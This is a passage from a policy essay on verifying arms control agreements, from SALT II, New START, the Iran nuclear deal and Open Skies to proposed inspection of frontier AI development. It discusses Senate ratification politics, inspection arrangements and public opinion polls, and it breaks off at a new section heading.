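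In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence told senators in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) that it thought the United States could count most of the weapons covered by SALT II with high or fairly high confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were harder to monitor, and confidence was low for a few provisions. The committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in the treaty's text. But overall it found that the treaty would make monitoring easier, because without it the Soviet Union could hide its forces as much as it liked.

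The committee did not say whether all this made the treaty verifiable. Mohr (1979) reported in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact*, a New York Times article, that people in the Senate widely assumed the committee had softened its report to satisfy the treaty's opponents. On the day the report came out, the White House announced in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) that the findings justified calling the treaty "adequately verifiable". Glenn told CBS that he was "at odds" with the administration because good monitoring depended too much on equipment still under development. He had attended most of the committee's meetings and still disagreed with the White House about what the evidence meant, which supports Gallagher's argument that judging verification is a political problem.

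Some senators did change their minds in the treaty's favour. A 1979 press report, *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, reported that two Democrats, Joseph Biden and James Exon, had decided the treaty was verifiable.

### What Carter offered

Carter promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and then cancelled the B-1 bomber. Senators had shown their distrust early, in 1977, when 40 of them voted against Paul Warnke, his choice of chief negotiator. Only 34 votes would be needed to block a treaty. After the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that Carter had to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

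The Joint Chiefs agreed to support SALT II fairly easily after Carter made concessions on defence, but he also needed a senator to endorse it. He tried to win over Henry Jackson, the Democrats' leading hawk, and kept Jackson's preferred general on the negotiating team. The general resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter's staff then hoped that Howard Baker, the Republican leader, would endorse it. They expected Baker to demand "a huge and well-publicized price", but in June he came out against the treaty. Carter had campaigned for Baker's opponent the year before, which probably made Baker less willing to help him.

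Sam Nunn of Georgia, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, made his support for SALT II conditional on higher military spending. Carter had asked for it to grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter objected publicly in July. Inflation was high, and his staff worried that he would appear to be buying votes for the treaty. But he made a partial concession in October, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent.

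Other senators also wanted more military spending. In September the Senate had voted 55 to 42 for a budget resolution that called for about $40 billion more over three years, and in October the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, refused to schedule a vote on the treaty until he had seen the administration's military plans. Five days after Carter's December announcement, Nunn and 18 others wrote to complain that the United States was still falling behind. Carter could not simply keep raising his offer, because three senators who wanted deeper disarmament, including George McGovern, had warned him against building more of the weapons that the treaty left out. Kreps and colleagues' model has only one pivotal senator, so it cannot show a president losing votes on one side while gaining them on the other.

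Events abroad led senators to demand more for their votes. In August, American officials publicly debated whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was there to fight, and some senators refused to vote for the treaty until the brigade left. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November, 9 to 6. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

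### How close was SALT II?

Kreps and colleagues think Carter nearly succeeded. According to them, Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. In December, Nunn was reportedly leaning towards voting yes. But he had just signed a letter asking for more, and by September more Americans opposed the treaty than supported it.

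Nunn was also an imperfect example of the hawkish endorser. Kreps and colleagues measure hawkishness by senators' positions on a general left-right scale of voting, which puts Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. Their model implies that such an endorser would back any safe treaty the pivotal senator could accept, without asking for a payment. The scale is probably at fault, since a senator can be moderate on taxes and hawkish on missiles, but that would also make it a weak test of the theory.

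Platt, who worked at the research institute RAND, mainly blames Carter's political management. Officials presented SALT II as a modest step towards a better treaty later, which invited discussion of its faults. They also took too long. In March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts than the two governments had already outlined, but the treaty he eventually signed was largely based on the earlier outline. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if it had come 8 to 12 months earlier.

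These explanations overlap. Carter lost the Senate's confidence by cancelling the B-1. Platt counts this as part of his mismanagement, and Kreps and colleagues count it as evidence that he looked like a dove. Delay was a separate problem, because a hawkish president who took two and a half years to finish the talks would also have risked a crisis before the vote.

The unratified treaty still had some effect. As Platt noted in 1982, the Reagan administration was keeping to its terms.

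### New START and the $85 billion

New START, which Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. These inspections replaced those under START I, a 1991 treaty that had expired in December 2009.

Obama expected an easy vote because the Senate had unanimously approved a similar treaty in 2003. George W. Bush had negotiated that treaty in a few months, and it relied on START I for inspections. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but he could not get the Senate to strengthen it. Obama's treaty, New START, had a complete new inspection system, and 26 senators voted against it. If verification had been the senators' main concern, New START should have been easier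 to pass. However, Russia had invaded Georgia in the meantime, which gave senators a new reason for caution, and the longer text gave them more to question.

Some Republicans said openly that Obama himself was the problem. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who believed in eliminating nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively with Moscow. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but Obama could not.

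Republican senators left most of the bargaining to Jon Kyl, who had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999. The administration contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for modernising nuclear weapons. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total that officials rounded to $85 billion. Kyl still turned against the treaty that month.

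In the model, the endorser gets the payment if and only if he supports the treaty. But Kyl had won the promise of the money without giving anything in return. Obama kept the offer open, and another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, agreed to endorse the treaty. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents supported it in a newspaper article. The second most senior general, James Cartwright, also supported it.

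The Senate voted on 22 December 2010, in the last days before the new Senate took over. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and got 71, including 13 from Republicans. The timing mattered because Obama's side was about to shrink from 58 seats, counting two independents, to 53. If everyone voted, he needed at least nine Republicans in the old Senate and would have needed 14 in the new one.

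The $85 billion probably overstates the premium. Obama accepted that the arsenal needed modernising and would have spent some of the money without a treaty, although he said the $80 billion was more than he preferred. The extra $4.1 billion is easier to connect to the vote, because he added it just as he was losing Kyl's support. Nobody knows whether the treaty would have passed with less spending. Supporters of disarmament complained that he had agreed to a large nuclear weapons programme in return for modest limits.

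### Voters and the other government

Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of the model because few follow arms control closely. In December 2010 a Pew survey found that a majority supported New START, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing. Senators could therefore bargain over the treaty without much fear of the public, and voters were more likely to hear about it than about the spending that had won Senate votes for it.

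Voters are harder to ignore in the case of SALT II. Between 1978 and 1981 the share of Americans who told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence rose from 32 to 51 per cent. Nunn was asking Carter for higher defence spending, which more and more people wanted. The model cannot show how far this change in opinion increased what Nunn demanded for his vote, or how much of the spending increase Carter would have had to make anyway.

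The other government is also passive in the model, making one fixed concession and then either complying or cheating. A real government might refuse to reduce its weapons if the president was promising the Senate a large military build-up, though Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. A president might also use a difficult Senate to get better terms abroad, by telling the other side that senators would reject anything weaker. The endorser could still ask for more once the president had signed.

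The model covers the process only up to ratification, but the other government can stop cooperating at any time afterwards. Russia did this with New START, and no concession to American senators could have prevented it.

### Eighteen inspections a year

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the only extension its text allowed. The extension did not require another Senate vote, so Biden did not have to offer senators concessions for their support. Inspections had still not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

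That November, in the podcast episode *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein 2022), two arms control specialists discussed how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war. A few months later, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements. In 2023, two Democrats in Congress proposed that the United States work with Russia to extend the treaty again and resume inspections, according to Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*. When the treaty expired in February 2026, inspectors had carried out inspections for only about nine of its fifteen years. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that each government had come to rely largely on its own intelligence to judge the other's compliance.

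American voters had wanted to keep the treaty. For *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, Kull, Gallagher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,264 registered voters in January 2019. They told respondents about the 18 inspections a year and showed them one argument for extending the treaty and one against. The argument against was that Russia had violated the 1987 missile treaty and that the United States should keep its options open.

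| | All (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the argument against extension convincing | 44 | 55 | 34 |
| Favoured extension | 82 | 77 | 89 |

Many Republicans must have found the case against extension convincing and still favoured extension. Those answers came before the war in Ukraine, while inspections were still taking place, so they cannot show what the same people would have said in 2023 about a treaty Russia was no longer fully observing.

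NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports a YouGov poll, from around the time New START expired, in which 91 per cent of Americans, including 89 per cent of Trump voters, supported capping the American and Russian arsenals. NTI commissioned the poll with another advocacy group and was campaigning for new limits. It is easier to favour a cap on both countries in principle than a particular treaty, as Carter discovered with SALT II. NTI also admitted that few people knew New START was expiring. Its posters in Washington quoted Trump's remarks in favour of nuclear restraint, because he could decide what to do next without asking the Senate.

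Putin's government offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. As reported, the offer covered the number of warheads and would not by itself have brought back inspectors. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, Washington wasn't interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told Коммерсантъ that no dialogue was taking place.

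Russia had conditions for a wider treaty too. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that future talks could not ignore British and French nuclear weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relayed a report from the Russian broadcaster RT.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that officials had expected little. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement to replace New START.

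## Leaving inspection agreements: the Iran nuclear deal and Open Skies

Obama made major concessions to get New START through the Senate in 2010. Five years later he reached a nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and did not ask the Senate to ratify it. Iran was offered relief from economic sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme and unusually thorough inspection. Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia also took part. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. In 2020 he also withdrew it from the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1993 and which let members photograph each other's territory from the air.

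### What inspectors could do in Iran

Iran already belonged to the NPT, so the IAEA had a right to check the nuclear material it declared. The 2015 deal added limits and let inspectors follow uranium through each stage of production. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which suits power stations and is far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. During that period inspectors could enter the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. Instruments measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals transmitted their status. Inspectors would also monitor the output of Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20, so to run a secret enrichment plant Iran would have needed to hide its supply of ore and centrifuges as well as the building.

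Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which Brazil still refuses to do, and the deal set no end date for that commitment. But Iran applied the protocol only provisionally and had up to eight years to seek ratification from its parliament.

Access to undeclared sites caused the most argument. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* describes the process. If Iran could not explain a suspicious site, the IAEA could ask to see it, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union had seven days to decide, by at least five of eight votes. Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit without help from a Western member.

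Obama said the Iran deal gave inspectors access "where necessary, when necessary". The Wisconsin Project pointed out that access could take 24 days and that the procedure for settling disputes over it would expire after 15 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained in *Delayed Inspections JCPOA Provisions for IAEA Access to Suspicious Sites* that the outline published in April 2015 had simply required Iran to grant access. The deal improved on the IAEA's ordinary rules, which set no deadline for such disputes, but 24 days might be long enough to remove computers or small equipment. Uranium is harder to clean up, and inspectors found traces of it at undeclared sites. They then spent years trying to get an explanation from Iran, which a deadline for access could not force it to give.

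The first disputed site was Parchin, a military base where Iran had allegedly tested explosives for a warhead. *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2015) reports that the IAEA's director entered a building there in September 2015 and saw signs of recent renovation. Iranians helped collect samples there while the agency watched. Critics said that Iran was inspecting itself, and the agency replied that the method was technically sound.

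### How Congress reviewed the deal

John Kerry, by then secretary of state, told a House committee that the Iran deal was not a treaty "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015) objected in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* that this was mere expedience. Kerry was exaggerating, since New START had passed less than five years earlier. But Republicans now held 54 Senate seats, and in 2012 the Senate had rejected even a convention on the rights of disabled people.

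The Iran nuclear deal was legally weaker than most executive agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), both the Obama and Trump administrations treated the unsigned text as a political commitment that did not legally bind the United States.

Congress still insisted on a review, and a law passed in May 2015 gave it 60 days to consider the deal. It could stop Obama from lifting certain sanctions only by passing a resolution of disapproval and then overriding his veto with two-thirds of each house. Thirty-four senators, enough to block a treaty, would therefore be enough to save the deal by upholding his veto. Ballotpedia's *Iran nuclear agreement* records that the only senator to vote against the law was Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who argued that the Constitution required a treaty.

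The table combines figures from Davenport and Arms Control Association's *Bill Allowing Vote on Iran Deal Approved* (2015).

| Vote in 2015 | For | Against | Party division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate, May: review law | 98 | 1 | Cotton alone opposed it |
| House, May: review law | 400 | 25 | Mostly Republicans opposed it |
| Senate, 10 September: end debate on disapproving the deal | 58 | 42 | Four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans |
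| House, 11 September: approve the deal | 162 | 269 | 25 Democrats joined the Republicans |

The Senate needed 60 votes in September to move to a final vote, so the Democrats were able to prevent one and Obama never had to use his veto. If the deal had been a treaty, its 42 supporters would have been 25 short of the 67 votes needed.

Some of the opposition clearly concerned the deal itself. The four Democrats included Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, and Chuck Schumer, who later became the party's leader in the Senate. *Iran nuclear deal survives* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that on 10 September the House also voted 245 to 186, along party lines, that Obama had not given Congress all the documents. The two House votes suggest that about two dozen Democrats disliked the deal but would not vote to criticize how Obama had handled it.

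Both parties could see that the deal might not outlast Obama. In March, Cotton and 46 other Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. In remarks collected by the United States Institute of Peace, Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that a vote of disapproval "opens the door for the next president". At a U.S. House hearing in July, a Democrat asked Kerry whether a future president could refuse to keep to the deal. Kerry said "Absolutely," but predicted that no president would do so if the deal was working.

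Iran's parliament, the Majlis, also reviewed the deal and approved it in October 2015 by 161 votes to 59. Conservatives there complained that Iran was giving up too much, especially by letting inspectors near military sites.

### Two ways of asking about the deal

Polls in 2015 found either majority support for the deal or majority opposition among those who gave an opinion, depending on how the question was asked. In July, The Washington Post and ABC News told people that the agreement would lift sanctions in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons, that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities, and that sanctions would return if Iran broke the agreement. The Pew Research Center, polling over some of the same days, asked about the agreement without describing its terms.

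| Poll | Who answered | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post–ABC, July 2015, terms described | All respondents | 56 | 37 |
| Pew, July 2015, terms not described | The 79 per cent who had heard of the deal | 38 | 48 |
| Pew, September 2015, terms not described | All respondents | 21 | 49 |

The July polls covered different groups, which could account for part of the gap, but how the deal was described probably mattered more. The Post–ABC question described the deal as its negotiators hoped it would work, and left out the 24 days and the expiry dates. Even so, 64 per cent of the same respondents were not confident that the deal would stop Iran from producing nuclear weapons. Americans had similarly supported the 1987 missile treaty without much trust in the Soviets.

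Pew's respondents had to rely on what they already knew, and much of that came from politicians arguing about the deal. By September only 6 per cent of Republicans approved, compared with 42 per cent of Democrats. Party cues are a likely explanation for the gap, but Democratic approval had also fallen since July, while a Democratic president was promoting the deal. Across the whole public, the share with no opinion rose from 22 to 30 per cent. Neither poll can show how much party cues mattered, because neither told only a random subset of respondents where the parties stood.

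Question wording again affected the results in the spring of 2018. Pew found 32 per cent approving of the deal and 40 per cent disapproving, while 63 per cent told CNN that the United States should not withdraw. These answers are compatible, because a person can dislike an agreement and still think leaving it would be worse.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

Some members of Congress took the same position. Cardin and Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had both voted against the deal in 2015 but later argued for enforcing it instead of leaving.

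Trump objected that the Iran deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and that inspectors had too little access to military sites. Democratic critics shared several of these objections. But no inspection had found a violation that forced him to act, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The withdrawal instead followed a change of party in the White House. Trump and several of his rivals for the Republican nomination had campaigned against the deal, and as president he could leave it without a vote in Congress.

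Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. It allowed most of the extra inspections until 2021, when the Majlis forced the government to end them. Conservatives had won the parliamentary election of February 2020 after the authorities barred many of their opponents from standing. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days the Majlis passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless Iran got relief from sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani's government objected that this would damage diplomacy, but it complied in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal.

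Rouhani, like Obama, faced a legislature controlled by opponents of his agreement. But Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final word on nuclear policy and let the law take effect. The vote in the Majlis is also poor evidence of what Iranians wanted, because the authorities had barred so many candidates from running.

President Biden tried to revive the deal. Talks in Vienna produced an outline, but Iran rejected compromise packages in March and August 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Iran had asked for assurances that another president would not withdraw, which was reasonable given American polarisation, but Biden could not bind his successors. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry into the uranium traces, which was still open because Iran had failed to explain them. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

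### War and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because of the unexplained traces. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on the day the Israeli bombing began, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

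The Majlis responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) cites safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as the reasons. Decisions about access went to the Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior officials and commanders. Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) shows this arrangement still applied a year later.

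France, Germany and Britain started the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025. The EU restored its own sanctions in September, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The memorandum gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but they did not reach one in that time.

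In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps some of this uranium. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports they had seen no other site.

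Iranian officials say that inspection could help their enemies. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested that the request to see the bombed sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Soviet officials had a similar fear about the Baruch Plan. Iran is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the countries demanding inspection have already attacked it and might again. But the fear does not cancel Iran's duties under the NPT. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) points out that the NPT contains no clause suspending inspections until the IAEA condemns an attack. It also notes that Iran chose to build up its highly enriched uranium after the American withdrawal, far beyond any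 plausible civilian need.

The war therefore explains Iran's refusal of access since June 2025 better than party politics does. Polarisation contributed earlier by making the deal easy to abandon, but Iran decided how far to enrich uranium, and Israel and the United States chose to bomb its nuclear sites.

Voters may have made another attack less likely, but they gave Trump little reason to pursue inspection. In an AP-NORC (2026) poll taken days before the February attack, 88 per cent of Americans said that cooperating with international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should be at least a moderate priority. Forty-eight per cent were very or extremely concerned about Iran's nuclear programme, the same share as in January 2019. When the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance blamed the war, which had raised consumer prices. Eight days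 after Vance's statement, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

Iranian politicians are arguing over whether to remain in the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate, and the Russian magazine Профиль reports that bills to leave are before parliament. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 5 December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that talks could resume if Washington was serious (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

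### Observation flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea of mutual aerial photography. Members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Its purpose was to let each country see that its neighbours were not preparing an attack. It did not limit weapons or provide for on-site inspection of military bases.

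Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country that wanted to fly over another gave at least 72 hours' notice. After the unarmed aircraft arrived, the hosts could examine it and its cameras, and they received the flight plan at least 24 hours before the flight began. Host officers also flew on board. The host could restrict a route for air safety but not to keep an area secret. The cameras could show objects down to about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

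American satellites took better pictures than the Open Skies planes, so the United States learned less from the flights than allies with few or no satellites. Those allies could also use the photographs openly, whereas governments usually keep satellite intelligence secret.

From 2014, Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent states. In September 2019 it refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise. The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit with restrictions of its own, including on flights over Hawaii.

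Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how serious these violations were. In October 2019 Cotton and another Republican senator, Ted Cruz, introduced a resolution that called for withdrawal and argued that the flights added little to American intelligence. Democrats accepted that Russia had not fully complied but still thought the treaty was worth keeping. When Trump announced the withdrawal in May 2020, Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called it reckless. Ten European governments, including France and Germany, said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the decision. The formal American notice did not accuse Russia of a material breach, the kind of violation that would let other members suspend or end the treaty.

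### Whether ratification makes an agreement last

The Senate's approval did not prevent withdrawal from Open Skies. As FAS's *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS* notes, the Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", and presidents have long ended them without asking the Senate. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in such decisions, including for political agreements like the Iran deal. Congress had tried to delay withdrawal from Open Skies with a law requiring 120 days' warning before Trump gave notice of leaving. His administration ignored it, claiming it interfered with the president's powers. The treaty's own six-month notice period still applied and ended in November 2020, after Trump had lost the election but before Biden took office.

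The United States stayed in Open Skies for almost 19 years and in the Iran deal for under three. But a treaty needs broad support to win two-thirds of the Senate, and that support may explain more of the difference than ratification itself. The Reagan administration largely kept to SALT II for years, although it was never ratified and Reagan had attacked it as a candidate.

Ratification can also make an agreement harder to rejoin. Biden had criticised Trump for leaving Open Skies, but in May 2021 he decided against returning, citing Russian violations. Lawyers disagreed about whether rejoining would have required another two-thirds vote in the Senate, where his party had only 50 seats. Russia then left as well. Biden could have returned to the Iran deal without such a vote, and he tried to, but Iran refused the terms.

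Avoiding ratification in 2015 moved the main American obstacle from the Senate to the next presidential election. But the deal gave inspectors five years of additional access, from January 2016 to February 2021, whereas a treaty that the Senate rejected would have given them none. The June 2026 memorandum had the same weakness as the deal because it would only waive American sanctions, which a later president could restore.

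## Inspection of advanced AI development

No international agreement lets inspectors examine the development of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2026 the idea of such inspections moved from specialist papers into ordinary politics. In September one leading company promised to give outside evaluators desks in its offices, and later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which they will hire auditors. Both plans concern supervision within one country, whereas an international agreement would require the United States to let foreigners, probably including Chinese officials, check what American companies do with their computers.

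### What inspectors would examine

Companies create the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process text and other data for weeks or months. A run produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Before release, the company usually tests whether the model can help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon. An agreement could limit the chips or the size of the training run, or require particular tests, and inspectors would have to check different things in each case.

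*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, starts by turning broad goals into checkable claims. Nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but a government might be able to check that a certain data centre trained no model above an agreed size between March and June. The paper describes three complementary approaches to such claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

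Other proposals suggest what oversight and proof could involve. Oversight relies on people, including auditors and whistleblowers. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, discusses audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Proof relies on cryptography, which, according to Lawfare, could let one country run an agreed program on its secret data and show the other country the result. The second country could be certain that the right program had run on the right data without seeing the data.

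*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods of checking compliance, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices.

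A data centre is easier to inspect than a biological laboratory in one respect, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which inspectors can measure. However, companies also use the same chips to run models for customers, so counting chips does not show what they have been computing. To find out, inspectors would need some access to the computing work itself, which is what companies and armies most want to hide. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the two governments agree on a short list of facts to check and keep everything else secret, including the weights, the training data and the customers' data. Brazil made a similar offer over its centrifuges at Resende. If the cryptography for these checks works as its designers hope, it would ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe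 and Vaynman describe.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The report also finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need large investments. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' warning, because governments have mostly not made that effort. Both assessments assume that dangerous models will keep needing big data centres. If developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips, inspectors who count chips would catch less.

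Drawing on past arms control, Uppsala University (2026) suggests relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection when the data look wrong. It bases this on international bodies such as the IAEA, which use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. But Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements, finds that in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two countries, the countries did the inspecting themselves. An American-Chinese agreement would therefore have to combine heavy use of remote monitoring with direct inspection by the two countries, a combination that has been rare. If it followed the usual pattern, inspectors from each country would visit the other's data centres.

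### Rules for American companies

American pollsters have asked about rules for AI companies in several ways, and each time large majorities have wanted such rules. The table shows results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 2025 Gallup survey, a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The last is an advocacy poll from an institute that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development, as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* notes.

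| Poll | What respondents preferred | For (%) | Against (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86 | 9 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if this slows development | 80 | 9 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully instead of rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 |
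| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 78 | 8 |

The institute made its preferred answer easy to choose by telling respondents that the standards would stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and that without regulation all responsibility would fall on users. Even so, its result was no higher than the others. The results of the first two questions are harder to dismiss because both questions mentioned a drawback.

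Distrust of the industry may explain part of this. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

People agree much less about who should write the rules. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Quinnipiac asked about "independent safety standards" without specifying who would set them, so one respondent might have imagined a federal agency, another a private laboratory, and a few an international body.

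The closest question to domestic inspection is in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Steven Kull's Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland. Kull's group surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, after showing them a briefing and arguments from both sides. Seventy-eight per cent wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, with Republicans slightly more favourable than Democrats. Seventy-four per cent would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained such programs. Majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, but the majorities were larger for the arguments in favour of regulation. However, these questions were about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical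 treatment, and auditing a hiring program is a much smaller matter than inspecting a frontier laboratory.

### Working with other countries

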